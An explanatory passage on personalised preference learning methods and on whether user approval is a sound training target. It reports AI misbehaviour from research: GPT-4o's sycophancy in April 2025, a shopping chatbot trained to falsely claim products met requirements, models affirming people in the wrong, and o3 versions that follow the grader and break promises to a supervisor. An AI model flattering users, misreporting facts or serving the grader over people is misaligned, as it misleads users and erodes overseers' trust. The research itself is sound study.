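Much of the variation between users may come from how they weigh a few common goals, such as detail, humor and caution. *Rewarded soups* (2023) describes a way to adjust these weights after training. Developers fine-tune one copy of the same initial model for each goal and then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Kθ_K,

where θ_k are the parameters of the policy for goal k and the weights λ_k add up to 1.

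Averaging the copies' parameters can work because the copies all start from the same point. Without a shared starting point, averaging would normally produce a useless network. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the log-probability of a response changes roughly in proportion to the parameter change. The averaged model's log-probabilities are then close to the weighted average of the copies' log-probabilities. This corresponds to raising each copy's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, which is how Mixing Preference Optimization combines policies. The approximation gets worse as the copies' parameters move further apart.

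A merged model needs only one forward pass per token, no matter how many goals it combines. But servers usually process many users' requests together with one set of parameters, which is harder when each user has a different merged model. Merging low-rank adapters instead of whole models reduces this problem.

Multi-objective DPO, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a policy for one chosen set of weights. Suppose a dataset contains choices about goal 1, and a reward model r₂ already scores responses for goal 2. The best policy for the combined reward λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ has βρ as its implicit reward, up to a constant. Solving for r₁ and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

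−log σ([βρ(y_w) − βρ(y_l) − λ₂(r₂(y_w) − r₂(y_l))]/λ₁).

If the weights are equal and the chosen response scores one point lower than the rejected one on goal 2, the loss is 0.31 at the start of training, compared with 0.69 for DPO. This is because an unchanged policy already corresponds to a one-point lead for the chosen response on goal 1, which offsets its deficit on goal 2. The policy therefore needs to shift less toward the chosen response to fit the preference. Each set of weights takes about as much computing as one DPO run, plus the reward models for the other goals, so the method is more practical for a few sets of weights than for a separate set for each of a million users.

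Both methods require developers to choose the goals in advance, and users to know how much they value each one.

### LoRe: a few numbers per user

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn both the goals and the weights from people's choices. Their method, low-rank reward modeling, writes the reward of user i as

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R₁(x, y) + w_i2 R₂(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y).

All users share the components R₁ to R_B. Each user has B weights, which are at least zero and add up to 1, so a new user adds only B − 1 free parameters. Recommendation systems use the same idea to predict which films someone will like from a few of their own ratings and many other people's.

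A frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix converts these into B scores, one for each component. With ten components, the matrix has 40,960 entries. Each user's ten weights take up 40 bytes at four bytes per number, so the weights for a million users take up 40 MB.

Training fits the matrix and the existing users' weights together, using the usual logistic loss. For a new user, the matrix stays fixed and training fits only the weights. Suppose the two components are detail and brevity, and a long reply scores four points higher than a short one on detail and four points lower on brevity. If a user's weight is w on detail and 1 − w on brevity, the long reply scores 4w − 4(1 − w) = 8w − 4 points higher overall. Someone who picks the short reply in three of four such comparisons gets w = 0.36. If that person picks it all four times, w falls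 to zero, the most extreme preference for brevity the model allows.

The method can learn only the preferences that the shared components cover. If they cover length and formality but not humor, the method can't learn that a user likes jokes, however many choices the user makes.

LoRe predicts which response a user will prefer but doesn't generate responses. A developer can generate several replies and pick the one LoRe scores highest for the user, but this multiplies the computation needed for generation. Bose and colleagues also describe a version with B policies in place of B reward components. Combining those policies using the user's weights takes B passes per token, unless the developer merges their parameters as in rewarded soups.

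### A vector or an ideal point

Variational preference learning uses a network to describe the user. In the method of Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, an encoder reads several of a person's choices and outputs a normal distribution over a vector z. The reward model then receives z along with the prompt and response. Training minimises

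−E[log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z))] + KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed prior. The second term keeps the vectors close to the prior unless the choices justify moving them. A new user needs no extra training, because one pass through the encoder produces the vector.

Scores for different users can be on very different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy on all of them. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each raw score with the average chance that the user would prefer the response to others, which is a Borda score for one person instead of a population.

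The researchers simulated users with UltraFeedback's ratings. One type of user cared only about helpfulness and the other only about honesty, and the researchers removed the pairs on which both agreed. With Llama 2 7B, the method predicted 76% of choices, compared with 47% for a single shared reward. With GPT-2 and four types of user, the method predicted 61% and the shared reward 53%. Because the data was selected this way, a shared reward could hardly do better than chance.

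In this setup, a new user would answer between two and eight questions from a fixed set. The method still beat a shared reward when 25% of the answers were wrong, and it did no worse than the shared reward when half were wrong, which made them uninformative. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. The experiments with language models tested only the reward model, not a personalised policy.

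Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, give each user an ideal point. Their method places responses in a space and assumes that people prefer whichever response is closer to their own ideal point, a model that comes from psychology. The gap in favor of y₁ over y₂ is

(distance from y₂ to the ideal point)² − (distance from y₁ to the ideal point)².

Suppose short, medium and long summaries lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and someone's ideal point is 0.4. The squared distances from that point are 0.16, 0.36 and 2.56. If a logistic curve turns the differences between these into probabilities, this person chooses the short summary over the medium one 55% of the time and the medium one over the long one 90% of the time. A person with an ideal point of 1 would like the medium summary best.

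To reduce the number of labels, PAL makes each ideal point a weighted average of K shared prototypes. In the example, a user with 80% of the weight on a prototype at 0 and 20% on one at 2 has an ideal point of 0.4. A new user again adds only K weights.

PAL takes little computing power to train. For one experiment on Reddit summaries, the reward model had 594,000 parameters on top of a frozen text encoder with about 105 million. A typical run took less than two hours, and a single consumer graphics card was enough. But going from one prototype to five raised accuracy on existing users only from 59.3% to 59.7%, and ten prototypes did no better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little real disagreement, because the labelers followed strict instructions and kept their jobs only if they agreed with the researchers often enough.

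### Accuracy on new users

Bose and colleagues tested the three methods on users who were not in the training data. The table shows how many of these users' other choices each method predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Choices from each new user | One shared reward | Variational preference learning | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
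| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM setup favors LoRe because its simulated users score responses with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, the same structure LoRe assumes. Each comparison also paired the responses a user scored highest and lowest out of eight, so even a shared reward did well.

For the Reddit labelers, who were real people, LoRe improved on a shared reward by 2.4 points. When the researchers trained on 100 instead of 150 choices from each of the 20 existing users, the difference grew to 6.2 points, mainly because the shared reward did worse. Part of LoRe's advantage may therefore come from making better use of a small dataset.

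The ten-point improvement on PRISM is harder to explain. Four choices between two responses have only 16 possible outcomes, so they can separate at most 16 kinds of user. PRISM's participants came from many countries and followed no common rubric, so their preferences varied more than those of the Reddit labelers. LoRe was equally accurate for new and existing users, while PAL's accuracy fell from 70.8% for existing users to 59.0% for new ones. Testing LoRe with the same average weights for all new users would help show how much the four choices contribute, because that version would be an ordinary shared reward.

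### Group preference optimization and prompting

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) predicts the preferences of a group, which can be a single person. It adds a small transformer that takes examples of how strongly a group favors certain answers and predicts the group's preferences for other answers. The language model first compresses each question and answer into a single vector, which keeps the transformer's input short. Training repeats the prediction task for many groups, so the transformer can adapt to a new group from examples without changing its parameters. The order of the examples doesn't affect the predictions.

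The tests used survey answers from 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. An answer's preference score was the share of the group that chose it, so the method was predicting how opinions were distributed within each group. On average, it beat the best alternative by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. The alternatives included naming the group in the prompt, adding examples of its answers to the prompt, and fine-tuning a separate model for each group.

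Of these methods, prompting takes the least computing to set up because it requires no training. A note such as "prefers short answers without jokes" takes up less than 100 bytes. A full history of twenty past comparisons, each with a 50-token prompt and two 200-token responses, adds 9,000 tokens to every request. Keeping the intermediate results for these tokens in memory takes about 4.7 GB for a model built like Llama 2 7B, although many newer models need much less.

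Zhao and colleagues' results may understate what prompting can do now, because they used Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, whose context windows limited the number of examples. But in 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, prompting with ten examples still led to a win rate 21 points below DPO's when the responses were varied. Each of these tests covered a single value rather than one person's mixture of preferences. Zhang and colleagues also argue that models have learned about values they do not express by default, so a prompt that states a preference outright might work better than examples that only imply it.

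### Calibrated ensembles

Developers can also represent disagreement without knowing who made which choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) train several reward functions and give each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

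No single ranking fits the earlier majority cycle between the list, the reassurance and the joke. Three rewards, one for each ranking in that population, reproduce every majority exactly when weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. For example, the first and third rewards score the list higher than the reassurance, and their weights add up to the correct 65%.

The number of rewards needed does not grow with the population, for the same reason that an opinion poll can be small. If k people drawn at random represent everyone, the expected squared error for a pair is at most 1/(4k). This bound is 0.031 for eight rewards, a typical error of 18 percentage points, and 0.01 for 25 rewards, or 10 points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

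They therefore add reward models to the ensemble one at a time. The first learns the vote shares, each later one learns the remaining error, and the procedure readjusts all the weights after every addition. This requires several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them. The four datasets they tested on averaged between 3.5 and 10 votes per pair, although PersonalLLM's votes came from models instead of people.

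With Llama 3 8B, two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible single reward on new prompts, and the gains faded at around six. The comparison treats a single reward as fully supporting one response in each pair, so its squared error on a 60/40 split is at least 0.16. A Bradley-Terry model that predicted a 60% chance of choosing the first response would have no error on that pair. The ensemble's advantage comes later, when each reward is used to train its own policy, because a policy trained on a single reward can exaggerate the majority's preference.

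A developer can sample one of these policies for each request, show users answers from all of them, or match each user to one policy. Eight policies with 7 billion parameters each take up 112 GB without adapters, and training time grows in proportion to the number of policies.

A pairwise-calibrated ensemble can still be wrong about what share of people like each response best. In the earlier example of a population divided over summary length, people split evenly on every pair of summaries, but nobody likes the medium one best. An ensemble that gives equal weight to all six possible rankings would match the even split on every pair, but the rankings that put the medium summary first would have a third of the weight.

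### What each method stores and runs

The table compares the cost of adding a user once the shared models exist.

| Method | Information from a new user | Stored for each user | Cost of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Weights on known goals | One weight per goal | One pass per token after merging |
| Multi-objective DPO | Weights on known goals | Nothing if a policy with those weights exists | One pass per token |
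| Variational preference learning | 2 to 8 choices in the tests | A vector, or the choices | One pass per token with a policy that accepts the vector |
| PAL | A few choices, or none if the user gets average weights | K weights | Several candidate replies to score |
| LoRe | About 4 to 50 choices in the tests | B weights | Several candidate replies, or B passes per token |
| Group preference optimization | Examples of a group's preferences | The examples | Several candidate replies to score |
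| Calibrated ensemble | None for random sampling | Nothing for random sampling | One pass per token with one policy |
| Prompting | A stated preference or past choices | Text | One pass per token, with a longer prompt |

### Where personalisation fails

With too few labels, a personalised reward can be worse than a shared one. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, adding prototypes reduced accuracy when each user had made only a few choices. Each added prototype is another weight to estimate for every new user. Starting new users with the average user's reward and adjusting it only as they make more choices would limit the damage, but people with unusual tastes would then wait longest for good answers.

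Much of the evidence comes from simulated users. Poddar and colleagues say they had to build their datasets because realistic preference data from diverse people did not exist at scale. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset that imitates 1,500 users with synthetic personas. Real people are less consistent than a formula, and what they want can change with the task.

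Even real data usually test only whether a method can predict people's choices between existing responses. Researchers cannot ask the people in a public dataset to rate new responses, so they often use AI judges instead. Bose and colleagues warn that judges trained on a single ranking of responses favor majority tastes. Such a judge could give a reply a low score for matching a user's less common preferences.

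Describing people by demographic group is a poor substitute for asking them what they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce complex views to stereotypes. According to Halpern and colleagues, models told to adopt a persona often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The Meta survey found far more variation within countries than between them. Methods that work from a person's own choices don't use group labels, but they still assume that the person resembles some mixture of earlier users.

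Some answers should be the same for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues reserve pluralism for questions without an established correct answer, so a model's answer about whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol should not depend on what the user likes to hear. But a reward fitted to a user's choices does not distinguish a preference for short replies from a preference for flattery. One safeguard would be to give factual accuracy the same large weight in every user's reward and let only the weights of the other components vary.

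Contested political questions are harder, because adapting to each user can create echo chambers. Halpern and colleagues see this as a reason to keep ensembles small, so that a user chooses among a few broadly shared viewpoints instead of getting one built for them alone. They say that on the most sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. But an answer that looks neutral can still favor one side through its framing, and a model that refuses too often is less useful to everyone.

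## Is pleasing users the right target?

Training on users' choices can reward flattery, and this happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had about 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

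OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways to use memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

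OpenAI did not give the weights, but a made-up example shows how a moderate change in them can reverse which reply training favors. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.06 lower overall, and training with β = 0.1 would multiply the reference model's odds of flattering by 0.55. At 40%, it scores 0.08 higher, and training would multiply those odds by 2.2.

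The tests before release did not detect the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI decided to launch. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward signal.

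A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account calls its explanation an early assessment, so it remains unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

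OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Approval before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's approval of advice changes once they learn its results. Their chatbot advises shoppers who need a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the table of every product's features, so the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one of three products or nothing.

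Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 gets a utility of 0.8.

For training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the shoppers and chose the better of two conversations. In the standard version, it chose right after the conversations and purchases. In the version with hindsight, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. When Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on the immediate judgments, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. The smaller model had learned to tell shoppers that products met their requirements when they did not.

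The researchers then trained two versions of Llama 3 8B with DPO and tested them with 200 people. Participants decided what to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
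|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models would have seemed equally good based on the first ratings alone. For the model trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

An immediate rating depends on what the person expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Rating in hindsight, after seeing a simulated outcome, removes this benefit because the outcome depends on the product and not on what the chatbot said about it. The simulation can contain errors, as long as the chatbot's claims do not influence those errors. The method also works with DPO, so the extra computing goes mainly into simulating outcomes when developers collect the labels.

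A shopping task suits this method unusually well because a single fact determines whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Relationship advice is one example, and flattery is common there.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models still affirmed what the person had done in 51% of cases.

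In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people each talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own life. One version endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality. Because the other version criticised people, this comparison cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

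In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

By the end, users of the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral version. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on time spent with others or on intellectual humility.

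In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer who chose a default by this vote would pick the flattering chatbot. Personalisation would let the other users avoid flattery, but those who preferred the flattering chatbot would still get it.

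These results do not prove that the majority chose badly. Feeling understood has value, and someone might accept a slight loss elsewhere in exchange. But the participants chose after short conversations, before they could notice any effect on their relationships.

### Models that aim at the grader

Training a model on accurate approval can still give it the wrong aim. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's responses, and this grader may be a reward model or a program. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to serve users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two kinds of model apart.

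Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain programming style while users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses the style more often than the second, the model is following the grader more than the users. The documents describe what the grader and users want but never how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

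Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of its reinforcement learning, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward, whether this conflicted with the wishes of users, the wishes of OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the results changed little between stages.

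In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
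|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late version nearly always kept its promise when the documents stated that honesty would earn reward, so keeping it in that condition is weak evidence of general honesty.

The increase was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main programming tests. The method may also be biased towards finding a preference for the grader. On a model deliberately trained to please users, it wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader on three of four tests. Any such bias matters less when comparing stages of the same run. The run was meant to improve capabilities, so the study is only indirect evidence about training on human preferences, but the same ambiguity arises whenever a grader stands in for what people want.

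### The case against preferences

Better feedback would address flattery and false claims, but some critics reject preferences as the target altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or humor. A recorded choice leaves those reasons out. Someone may prefer the fuller summary of the beach post because it is accurate or because it is warm. These reasons lead to different choices when a summary is warm but wrong, so a model that learns only the choice may generalize in a way the person would reject. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that without the reasons, we cannot tell real progress in someone's values from arbitrary change.

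A second objection is that some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. A person may prefer neither without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, but for many people it would not. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If a labeler has to pick a response anyway, the vote looks the same as one that reflects a real preference.

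Preferences also change, sometimes because people's surroundings are oppressive or addictive. A system that optimises for what people want now may change what they want later, and satisfying those new preferences would not be evidence that it had served them well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning a single reward score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort. For a general assistant, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to its role. A good assistant would leave hard choices to the user, respect values that may outweigh an immediate request, and refuse to harm others.

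On their account, RLHF already works partly this way. Labelers usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices reflect a standard rather than what they want for themselves. ChatGPT users aren't asked to apply such a standard when they give a thumbs-up. When OpenAI added those ratings to the reward in April 2025, it therefore changed what the feedback measured as well as how many people gave it.

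### What preferences still add

Standards leave out details that have to come from people's preferences. "Be helpful" does not settle whether the young man with the beach date wants a packing list or some reassurance, and he knows more about that than whoever wrote the standard. The hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues were preferences too, and they exposed false claims that the first ratings had missed. They also reflect how much a bad purchase bothered the buyer, which is not in the product's specifications.

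Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. The system would aim at what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. This works when preferences change because people learn something, but it gives no answer when someone's values change in other ways, because neither the old nor the new values are better informed.

Asking users about their satisfaction later is not enough either. Throughout the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful than the others and increasingly felt that it understood them, so a delayed survey would probably have favored it. The shoppers changed their ratings because they learned a relevant fact. Weighting long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised to do, would therefore help mainly where users find out how the advice turned out.

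### Fixed rules and user choice

Developers combine the two approaches by writing down some standards and leaving other matters to users. OpenAI starts from its Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy before the April update. In the versions from late 2025, users can change many defaults, such as tone, but neither they nor businesses that build on the model can override the highest-level rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines a short list of absolute prohibitions with defaults that businesses and users can adjust within limits. It also discourages flattery and accepts users' reliance on the model if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Such endorsement is a form of informed preference.

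The public has had some influence on these documents, but the companies make the final decisions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. In August 2025 it reported that about 1,000 people surveyed in various countries mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and it revised some passages where they did not. Anthropic had earlier trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write.

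Written rules still require someone to combine conflicting views. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is the result of aggregating people's preferences over principles, and that someone still has to decide what happens when the principles conflict. Any default will go against some people's wishes, although a user who dislikes it can at least change the setting.
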